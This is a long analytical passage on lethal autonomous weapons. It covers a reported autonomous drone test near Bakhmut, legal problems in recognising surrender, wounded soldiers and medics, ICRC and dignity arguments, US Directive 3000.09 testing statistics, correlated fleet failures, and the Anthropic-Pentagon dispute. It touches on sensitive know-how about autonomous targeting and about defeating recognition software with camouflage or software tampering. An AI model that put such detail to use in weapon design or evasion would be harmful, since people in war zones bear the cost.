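Several outlets have reported the test, but all rely on Kokhanovskyy's account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because officially Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Kokhanovskyy co-owns a drone company, so he has a commercial reason to promote its products. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, where officials said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax its ban on autonomous final attacks on people. A story about a successful test could help the case for relaxing it. But he described a modest result and admitted to something that Ukraine's rules forbid. The test probably took place, but the number of dead and how the software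 chose them are much less certain.

Why Ukraine stopped after one test is also unclear. An academic who commented on the New Scientist report concluded that the test must have shown drones are more effective with people in control. According to dev.ua, Kokhanovskyy blamed existing limitations, apparently meaning the government's ban. Without the hit rate, nobody outside the project can tell which explanation is right.

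A similar report had appeared in March 2021, when a UN panel of experts described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against retreating soldiers loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* treated this as a possible first case of a drone attacking people by itself. But the panel wrote only that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel didn't say for certain that they killed anyone.

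Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* reports that the panel worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media, and questions how anyone could know that the drones flew autonomously without equipment to intercept their radio signals. The panel described what the drones could do, and an operator may still have steered them that day. The evidence from Bakhmut is better on this point, because Kokhanovskyy was on the side that launched the drones and could know which mode they were in.

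Whether either case was a first also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Red Cross considers pressure mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, and by that definition autonomous weapons have been killing soldiers for more than a century.

### A surrendering soldier, a medic and a civilian with a rifle

It is lawful to attack a soldier who is asleep in a trench, but not one who is unconscious from a wound. Both appear on an infrared camera as warm, motionless shapes, so an observer would need to know what happened a few minutes earlier to tell them apart.

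Surrender is easier to see, but armies have never agreed on a single sign for it. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may also stagger towards the enemy's line to surrender and get treatment, and this movement looks much like an advance.

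Designers could make a drone break off its attack whenever its software detects a person with raised, empty hands. They could plausibly train software to do this, and it would save some lives. Enemy soldiers might fake surrender to escape, but an army can accept such escapes more easily when nobody is aboard the weapon. The software would have to keep checking during the dive, because a soldier who notices a drone 300 metres away, approaching at 30 metres a second, has about ten seconds to drop a rifle. The rule would not protect soldiers who are unconscious or too badly hurt to raise their arms.

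Medics usually belong to the armed forces, but the Geneva Conventions protect them as long as they do only medical work. They may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, so a profile for armed people in uniform will match them too. An armband with a red cross or red crescent distinguishes them from other soldiers. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 27 centimetres at 300 metres, so a ten-centimetre armband fills less than half a pixel. At 30 metres the armband is nearly four pixels wide, but the drone is then only one second from impact.

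A zoom lens would show the armband sooner if the software could point it at the right place. At night, an infrared camera may not show the cross at all, because it records heat, not colour. Medics who cover the armband for camouflage keep their legal protection. Behaviour helps somewhat, since a person kneeling over a casualty is probably treating them, but a medic running across a field to reach that casualty looks like any other soldier.

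Even a clear view of a civilian's rifle isn't enough to tell whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting. A farmer may carry one to guard livestock. The answer depends on what the civilian did before he came into the camera's view and what he means to do next.

People get this wrong too. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes an American drone crew in Nevada who watched the passengers of an Afghan pickup truck by infrared camera and could not see any weapons. The pilot remarked that people there hid them under their clothes. The absence of a visible weapon became a reason for suspicion, which made it hard for the passengers to look innocent. Software that searched only for rifles would not have made this inference, but software might learn to make it if engineers trained it on video that this crew had labelled.

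### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes his own error. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

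He writes that every input he had pointed in the same direction. Agreement is worth little, though, if the same reports would have come in whoever was at that location. This can be written as

odds after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if they are enemies / chance of the report if they are friends).

Suppose the odds were 4 to 1 that the figures on the ridge were enemies, which leaves a one-in-five chance that they were Rangers. If a report of movement is equally likely in both cases, the odds are still 4 to 1 after three such reports. If someone instead radios every friendly squad and finds none at that spot, and this result is ten times as likely when the figures are enemies as when they are Rangers, the odds rise to 40 to 1.

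Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from context, and Ramos argues that AI computes but does not make such judgments.

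The example is more convincing than the slogan. Current AI models can often describe what a person in a picture seems to be doing and give reasons, so his account of software that only compares pixels with learned patterns is a poor guide to what a future weapon could do. His own mistake also gives weak support to the case for human judgement. He was an experienced leader with good troops, and he considered the context but still reached the wrong conclusion. A machine given the same reports would quite possibly have made the same mistake.

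The human chain of command helped mostly after the first shots. Someone under fire could radio, and whoever heard the call could order the shooting to stop. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Near Bakhmut, no one would have known about a first mistake, and no one could have reached the drones after it.

People can also decline to kill when the law would allow it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, told an audience at Stanford about a young girl in Afghanistan who seemed to be scouting for insurgents while she herded goats. Her scouting may have made her a lawful target, but none of the Rangers suggested shooting her. As Pulse reports, Scharre asked how a designer could make a robot recognise that a lawful killing may still be wrong. Engineers could cover this case by forbidding a weapon to attack anyone who looks like a child, but it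 would be much harder to list in advance every other case where a lawful killing would be wrong.

Involving more people does not guarantee such judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mission in which a drone killed American troops even though personnel at four other locations were involved, from a base in Afghanistan to an analyst's desk in Indiana. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) raises the same doubt about software that recommends targets in Gaza and Ukraine, because the person who authorises an attack may not exercise meaningful judgement.

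### The Red Cross case for a ban

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that attack people directly, but states have not adopted one. It bases its legal argument on the user's duty to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. A commander can largely settle in advance whether tanks are lawful targets, but not whether soldiers are, because a soldier's status depends on signals that no designer can list completely.

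The law also forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may break this rule, especially in swarms, because they can be expected to strike people who are already out of the fight. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "we know everything will be dead" is uncomfortably close to what the rule prohibits, though it is a manufacturer's description of a product, not a military order.

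The ICRC also relies on precedent. Most states banned anti-personnel mines after seeing what they did to civilians, and states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. The ICRC says a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed them. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, someone had already developed such a weapon when the ICRC published its paper. But an army that ran one test and stopped would give up less under a ban than one that has built its tactics around such drones.

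The proposed ban would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. A drone that targets tanks also kills their crews, who can be wounded or ready to surrender. dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves, and the ban would permit many such attacks. The ban's practical benefit is that soldiers could stop matching the target profile by leaving their vehicle, which they couldn't do if the weapon targeted people.

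The ICRC's legal conclusion is that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a prediction about technology and war, and better evidence could overturn it. If a weapon recognised surrender, wounds and medics more reliably than soldiers do, the legal case against it would be much weaker.

### The argument from dignity

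The moral objection would remain even if better recognition cut the false-match rate from one in ten to zero, because it also applies to soldiers whom the weapon identifies correctly. Its premise is that killing someone is acceptable only if another person has considered that this is a human being and decided that the death is justified. When software kills because a sensor reading matches a profile, nobody has made that decision about the victim. By this standard, the killing is wrong even if the victim was a fighting soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot.

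The ICRC's 2026 paper leaves ethics aside, but the organization's 2018 report on the subject treated human dignity as a central concern. After the news about Bakhmut, one academic called the test horrendous and a theft of human dignity, according to Tom's Hardware. Ramos makes the related complaint that computers strip people of the features that distinguish them from one another.

One reply is to compare autonomous weapons with weapons that armies already use. A co-founder of the American drone company Anduril asked critics in 2024 where the moral high ground was in a landmine, which can't identify what has set it off, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*. This is a weak defence of weapons that target people, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a better comparison. Gunners who shell a trench from 20 kilometres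 away don't consider the individuals in it either, and few people think this alone makes the shelling wrong. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunners at least decided to kill the people in that trench at that moment. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, and sending a drone to search a single trench for one minute is close to what the gunners do.

A rule requiring a human decision is also harder to defend if machines become more accurate than people. If human operators wrongly kill three protected people in every hundred attacks and a machine would kill one, the rule leads to two more deaths per hundred attacks, among the people whose dignity it was meant to respect. Someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences can accept those deaths, but someone who treats dignity as one value among several has to say how many lives it is worth.

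If dignity matters, it is also a reason to object to hurried human approval. An operator who approves a target after two seconds, based on a symbol on a screen, has hardly considered the victim as a human being.

### Machines that are not afraid

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case for the other side in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots could one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because they would not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge. Most important, in his view, a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until the target is certain.

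A small calculation shows how much this could matter. An armed figure approaches a guard who can't tell whether it is an attacker. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *H* the harm of killing an innocent person, and *C* the loss if the guard waits and the figure attacks. Shooting has the lower expected loss only when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *C*).

If the guard is a soldier who would die, and both deaths count as 100, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the guard is a robot whose loss counts as 1, the threshold is 99 per cent. The robot can therefore hold fire in many situations where a frightened soldier would shoot, even if it is no better at recognising people.

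Heller (2023) extends the argument about fear to human psychology in general. He writes that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, but that decades of research on bias, emotion and physical limits show that no such soldier exists. He thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than people do. People do have a poor record. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the main phase of the 2003 war in Iraq. CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not remove the risk to civilians.

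Arkin's advantage depends on what the robot is for. It applies to a machine that guards a place and can wait. If the machine is protecting soldiers, their deaths belong in *C*, and the threshold falls again. Even a machine without fear waits only as long as its designers and commanders want it to. The Bakhmut drones were attacking, and a small drone that searches for targets soon runs out of battery, which gives its designers a reason to make it strike sooner. Kokhanovskyy described a weapon with no restraint at all.

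The comparison with a frightened soldier also overlooks the pilot of a remotely controlled drone, who isn't in danger from the person on the screen either. Armies can therefore already get much of Arkin's benefit while keeping a human decision. Crews who are safe still make mistakes, as did the one that grew suspicious of the Afghan pickup truck from thousands of kilometres away. But their error came from a wrong assumption, and training can build a wrong assumption into a machine too, which every copy would then repeat. Not every emotion causes errors, and pity may be what protects a child who is scouting for the enemy. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, whereas a drone will search whatever area its user enters.

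Nobody has published a test of whether machines or people are better at recognising surrendering, wounded or medical personnel in combat, so Arkin's prediction remains open. CNA describes a remedy that doesn't depend on which is better, which is to move some critical tasks from combat into earlier planning. International forces in Afghanistan did this from 2009, and CNA judges it more successful. One such task would be checking where every friendly squad is before a fight begins.

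### An area with only combatants

Some supporters of autonomous weapons would avoid the problem of recognizing targets by limiting where the weapons are used. *We Shouldn’t Be So Worried About Killer Robots* (The Daily Signal, 2015) makes this argument for attacks on tanks in deserts and warships on the open sea. By the same reasoning, a weapon may attack any person it finds in an area that holds only combatants.

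Somebody first has to know that the area holds only combatants. None of the reports on the Bakhmut test explains how the Ukrainians checked this, and Chasiv Yar, the nearest contested town, had been home to thousands of people. Some of the combatants could also be on the attacker's own side. Everyone on the ridge where Ramos gave his order may have been a combatant, but the shots still wounded two of his own Rangers.

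Even if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier at the start, the attack itself leaves some of them too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects them. Suppose that 20 fit soldiers hold a position and drones strike it one after another. Each strike kills the soldier it targets and wounds one other badly enough to put them out of the fight. The software recognises soldiers perfectly but can't tell the wounded from the fit, so each drone in effect picks at random among the survivors.

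| Drones used | Average number of strikes on soldiers already out of the fight | Share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 28% |

When the tenth drone arrives, 11 soldiers are alive and about seven of them are wounded, so its chance of hitting a wounded soldier is 62 per cent. The rate of false matches for "enemy soldier" is zero throughout. The example leaves out medics who come to help and soldiers who decide to surrender after the first explosions. Including either group would make the figures worse.

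Unlike a shell, which hits wounded soldiers incidentally, the drone selects a wounded soldier and flies at them. A defender of such an attack could fairly reply that gunners don't have to stop shelling a trench that others are still defending just because the first shell has caused casualties, but that point is about attacking the position as a whole.

The reply works best when all the drones strike at nearly the same moment, because then the attack hasn't yet wounded anyone or given anyone time to surrender. Designers could enforce this with a timer that gives the drones a few seconds to strike after the first explosion, then disarms the rest. This would waste some drones, and it wouldn't protect a medic or an already wounded soldier who was there from the start, so the commander would still need to check the position shortly before launch.

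## How a safety margin is set and proved: testing and approval in the United States

To apply a tolerable error rate, a commander needs to know roughly how often the weapon errs. Tests can show that the weapon's error rate is probably below some limit, though they can't measure it exactly. The safety margin is the gap between that limit and the tolerable rate. If one mistaken attack in 500 is tolerable for a mission, and tests show that the weapon probably makes fewer than one in 1,000, the margin is a factor of two.

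Directive 3000.09 governs how the US armed forces test and approve autonomous weapons. It gives no number for the tolerable rate or the margin.

### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. An operator who chooses only the target type, area and duration might exercise enough judgment for a torpedo in mid-ocean but far too little for a drone over a town.

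A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a loitering munition has 40 minutes to search and finds a doubtful match in the last minute. If its radio link works, it can send the picture to the operator and wait for an answer; otherwise it must end the engagement. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a 24-hour search of a hundred square miles can satisfy this rule.

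The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. This means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist in other documents. The standard of testing must match the potential consequences of a mistake, so a weapon that could hit an airliner needs more proof than one that could hit a decoy.

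An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition fits a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank, but it fits the Minab strike less well because the planners apparently intended to hit that building. A weapon could therefore do very well in tests of unintended engagements and still reliably destroy targets that someone had wrongly listed.

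### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target and that the program has a test plan. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the arrangements for detecting changes that could cause failures.

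The directive exempts four kinds of use:

| Use of the weapon | Who selects the target | Supervision required for the exemption | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking only targets or groups that an operator has selected | Operator | Not applicable | No |
| Defending a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment | Weapon | Yes | No |
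| Defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, by firing at equipment | Weapon | Yes | No |
| Acting on equipment by non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming | Weapon | No | No |
| Any other autonomous attack, including every attack aimed at people | Weapon | No exemption | Yes, twice |

The United States already varies its approval requirements for autonomous weapons by mission. The same gun and software can be exempt from two reviews when they defend a ship against missiles, but need both if the armed forces want to use them to search for trucks ashore. A commander may not move an exempt weapon to such a mission without specific approval. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must record why each one qualifies for the exemption.

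But the grading is coarse. Equipment includes aircraft with people aboard, so a supervised battery like the one that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would qualify for an exemption. The directive also does not distinguish between a base in an empty desert and one beside a city airport.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to justify. It is not limited to sudden or massed attacks, and holding fire often risks only a machine. Under the rule for when to check first, saving an uncrewed vehicle would rarely justify automatic fire at a truck that may have a family in it. The operator can still intervene, but the earlier cases show that this may help little when a weapon fires quickly.

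Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing any major new limits on development. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the process is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review. It also cites an official who declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

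### The unfinished update and the new command

The 2023 directive was the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023). President Trump ordered another on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security reported that the update was still pending on 24 July. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, though the department may have issued a new one without publishing it.

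The President's order leaves the direction of the update open, since it calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who fears that the department will move too fast to consider the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for faults that endanger their own troops or waste ammunition, but less so for faults that harm strangers, which an army may never discover.

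The directive's published text allows fully autonomous weapons after approval and does not require a human operator in the loop. However, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

Congress may settle some of this by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the review process law and add test criteria, according to the Arms Control Association. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Read literally, this could exclude a drone that flies with no link, like the ones near Bakhmut. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work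 against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters and field cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

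As Vincent describes them, these plans do not change the rules for testing or senior review, but the new command could change who applies those rules. At present, the heads of the military departments, the special operations commander and the directors of defence agencies must test their weapons and submit them for review, while regional and other combatant commanders must use each weapon only as approved. The new command is to have "service-like authorities", and Pentagon officials are to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December. If it buys weapons as well as using them, it could be testing drones it is under pressure to field. The senior officials and the test office would then be the main outside check.

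### How many clean trials a margin takes

Suppose a weapon fails in a share *f* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row produce no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the value of *f* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

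*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. After 300, they can say only that it is below 1 in 100. Ukraine's 2026 test of terminal guidance required two hits. Two hits in two attempts are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78 per cent, according to the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for such small numbers.

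Each failure makes the proof more expensive:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they continue until the result looks good enough, the 95 per cent no longer holds.

A manufacturer also has to design a weapon to be much more reliable than the limit requires for it to have a good chance of passing. A weapon that fails once in 2,000 trials on average meets the standard of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

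A trial for false matches has to include something the weapon could mistake for a target. Three thousand flights over an empty range would show that the drone stays in the air, but not whether it would attack a bus. In the earlier example of a search that passes 50 civilian trucks, testers would need 3,000 missions over similar traffic without a false match, or 150,000 encounters with single trucks without one, to show that the chance of a false match is below 1 in 1,000 per mission. At 20 flights a day, the missions would take five months.

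Recorded images and simulations are much cheaper, and the directive encourages their use for checking software changes. But pictures of the same truck are not independent trials. If a set of 3,000 images shows 100 trucks 30 times each, and the software responds the same way to every picture of a given truck, the set counts as only 100 trials. The limit is then about 3 per cent, 30 times higher than it would be with 3,000 independent trials.

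### Why a good result may not hold in battle

The calculation applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in clear weather and 100 in fog. The overall limit is 1 in 1,000, but the fog trials alone support a limit of only about 3 in 100, so a commander who attacks in fog has weaker evidence that the weapon is safe. New terrain causes the same problem. A weapon trained to recognise tanks in a desert may never have been shown a combine harvester, and could mistake one for a tank.

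**Enemy adaptation** is harder to allow for, because the enemy doesn't choose conditions at random. A pattern of netting that fools the software might appear in one of 10,000 ordinary scenes, but an enemy who discovers it can put it on every decoy, or on every ambulance if the aim is to embarrass the attacker. The directive therefore requires tests against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. These tests measure how long a skilled and well-informed team needs to find a trick that works. If the team finds one in an afternoon, 3,000 clean trials against passive targets give little assurance that the weapon would be safe against an enemy who adapts.

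**Software updates** can make earlier evidence obsolete. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly, since that is how engineers correct mistakes and respond to new decoys. But repeating the full test for target-recognition software updated every two weeks would take 78,000 trials a year. The directive instead calls for tests suited to each change, to check that critical safety features still work. This is a sensible compromise, but it can miss a fault that appears somewhere the engineers didn't expect. Reusing one set of test images also makes the results less reliable, because engineers gradually adjust the software to that set.

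Good design makes it easier to retest a weapon after software updates. If a timer runs on its own circuit and the target-recognition software cannot change it, the evidence for the timer remains valid when that software is updated. If one program handles every function, testers have to consider whether each change has affected any of them.

Combat also provides evidence, but only about mistakes that somebody discovers. Suppose an army uses a weapon 3,000 times and hears of no mistaken attacks. If investigators would discover only one mistake in five, the army can be confident only that the rate of mistaken attacks is below 1 in 200. The proposed repository of incidents would help most if the armed forces also examined strikes that nobody complained about.

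Written rules don't guarantee that any of this work gets done. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

### Better than which human?

Cummings's demand that an autonomous weapon outperform people is a relative standard, so it depends on which people the weapon is compared with. A rifleman under fire, a drone pilot hundreds of kilometres away, and a team with a lawyer and a week to plan will make different numbers of mistakes. The fair comparison is with the best alternative available to the commander for that mission. For a strike drone, this is often a pilot aided by the same recognition software.

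The test conditions also have to match those in the field. People do badly if testers give them half a second and a blurred picture, but they may do very well with a minute and permission to fly closer. Where jamming prevents a pilot from seeing anything, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may be artillery or no attack.

The comparison also depends on which errors the testers count. Suppose a human and a machine each see the same 100 vehicles. The human attacks 60, holds fire on the doubtful ones and is wrong three times. The machine attacks all 100 and is wrong four times. The machine has the lower error rate per attack, 4 per cent against 5, but attacks more vehicles by mistake. Testers should count missed targets too, since an enemy who escapes may kill someone later, but giving them the same weight as false matches would hide the errors that matter most in law. A cheap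 weapon may also lead an army to attack more often. If the weapon halves the error rate but the army makes ten times as many attacks, it will make five times as many mistaken ones.

Even a well-designed comparison of people and machines needs a lot of data. If people make mistakes in 2 per cent of attacks and the machine in 1 per cent, testers need roughly 1,800 attacks by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Nobody has comparable figures for people in combat, since armed forces investigate only some of the mistakes their members make. Testers can put pilots and software through the same exercises, but the pilots may behave differently than in combat because they know that nobody will die.

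### Certifying the target and the weapon

In a 2019 article in Technology and Society, Cummings proposed replacing "meaningful human control" with meaningful human certification. She argued that people should take responsibility before the rushed last moments of an attack. Commanders and their advisers would certify the decision about the target. Engineers and testers would certify that the weapon can carry out that decision reliably and, if it is to choose among targets itself, that it chooses better than people do.

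The proposal assigns responsibility at stages when people have time to think, and it would leave a record of who approved what. The American senior review already resembles the certificate for the weapon. The nearest equivalent to a certificate for the target is the commander's ordinary legal duty to verify the target.

Information about a certified target can go out of date, as it did for the school at Minab, so the certificate would need an expiry date. A building might need to be checked again within days, and a truck within minutes. For a weapon that searches for trucks over several hours, a commander could certify only a type of target and an area. That is much weaker than certifying a particular building, and supporters of human control can fairly object that it leaves the decision about each truck to the machine.

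Certifying the weapon raises the testing problems already described, and an armed force that wants the weapon has a reason to pass it. Civil aviation deals with this conflict of interest by giving the decision to a separate authority, but few states would let an outside body examine a new weapon. A certificate might make matters worse if it led crews to stop doubting the machine, as the Patriot crews did after 1991. It should therefore state the terrain, weather, targets and software version for which the evidence holds, so that a commander can see when a mission falls outside them.

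### One fault in every copy

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, warned in his 2016 report on operational risk that autonomous weapons of the same type could all fail in the same way at once. When a tired soldier misreads a scene, others nearby may not, but weapons running identical software in identical conditions will probably all make the same error.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistaken attack. The average is one mistaken attack a day, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that the drones make mistakes only in a certain kind of low sunlight, which occurs on one day in 100 and causes every drone to make a mistaken attack. The average is still one a day, but the mistaken attacks happen 100 at a time.

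Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault. An army that flew all 100 drones on each of 30 days would have 3,000 trials, but there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of those days had the wrong sunlight, in which case no trial would reveal the fault. Finding faults like this depends more on the number of different conditions tested than on the number of flights.

Time limits and fixed areas restrict what each copy of a weapon can do, but the total damage still grows with the number of copies launched. An army can limit the damage by sending five drones first, checking what they hit, and launching the rest only if the results are right. The army then loses the element of surprise, and it needs some way to see the results. This method does not work against a salvo of missiles, when every interceptor has to fire at once. Engineers can also install updates on a few weapons before the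 whole fleet. They can use two different recognition programs and require both to agree, though programs that learned from similar images may make the same mistakes.

An intruder who changes the software could cause the worst version of this failure, because the enemy could then choose when the fault appears. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack partly for this reason. A separate timer or physical switch also helps, provided nobody can reach it through the network that delivers updates.

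People also repeat one another's mistakes. Patriot crews had learned the same habits in the same training, and every reviewer of the Minab target relied on one old record. Software is easier to correct, because engineers who find a fault can fix every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one. But a large fleet can do a great deal of harm before engineers find the fault.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

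In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over contract terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites press reports that Anthropic had asked how the department was using Claude. Officials worried that the company might try to restrict some uses, and the Pentagon asked it and other AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm.

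In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted access for every lawful purpose and would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

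By their own accounts, the two sides disagreed about who should decide when the models were good enough, but they almost entirely agreed about what to do with the weapons at the time.

Neither side publicly gave a failure rate for a particular weapon and mission, so outsiders could not check the claim about reliability. Amodei's judgement also concerned the models of early 2026 and might not hold for better ones. Even a better general-purpose model would be much harder to test than a small program that recognises one type of radar, because it could do so many things that testers would struggle to cover them all. An army that put the same model into many kinds of weapon would also put any fault in the model into all of them.

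The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government should decide. Elected governments are accountable for the use of force, and a commander can't rely on a system that its supplier might withdraw during a war. The White House adopted this position in June, when it told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, though it allowed waivers of up to a year.

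However, refusing in advance to supply a product for a certain use is different from switching it off during a battle. Engineers who know a product will fail in some conditions have good reason to say so before anyone relies on it, and a supplier may know more about a model's weaknesses than the buyer does. But Anthropic was less able to judge the mission, including the alternatives and the consequences of waiting.

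"All lawful purposes" also protects less than it may seem to. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can already waive the senior review. A use that is now forbidden could become permissible without a vote in Congress or any improvement in the software. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing legislation that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force. A statute with test criteria would set a standard that neither the supplier nor the armed forces could change alone.

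## Proposed international rules that vary with target, place and duration

A law passed by Congress would bind only American forces. States have tried to agree on wider rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In September 2026 the group agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, which could be a treaty or something weaker. The elements are not binding, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted them.

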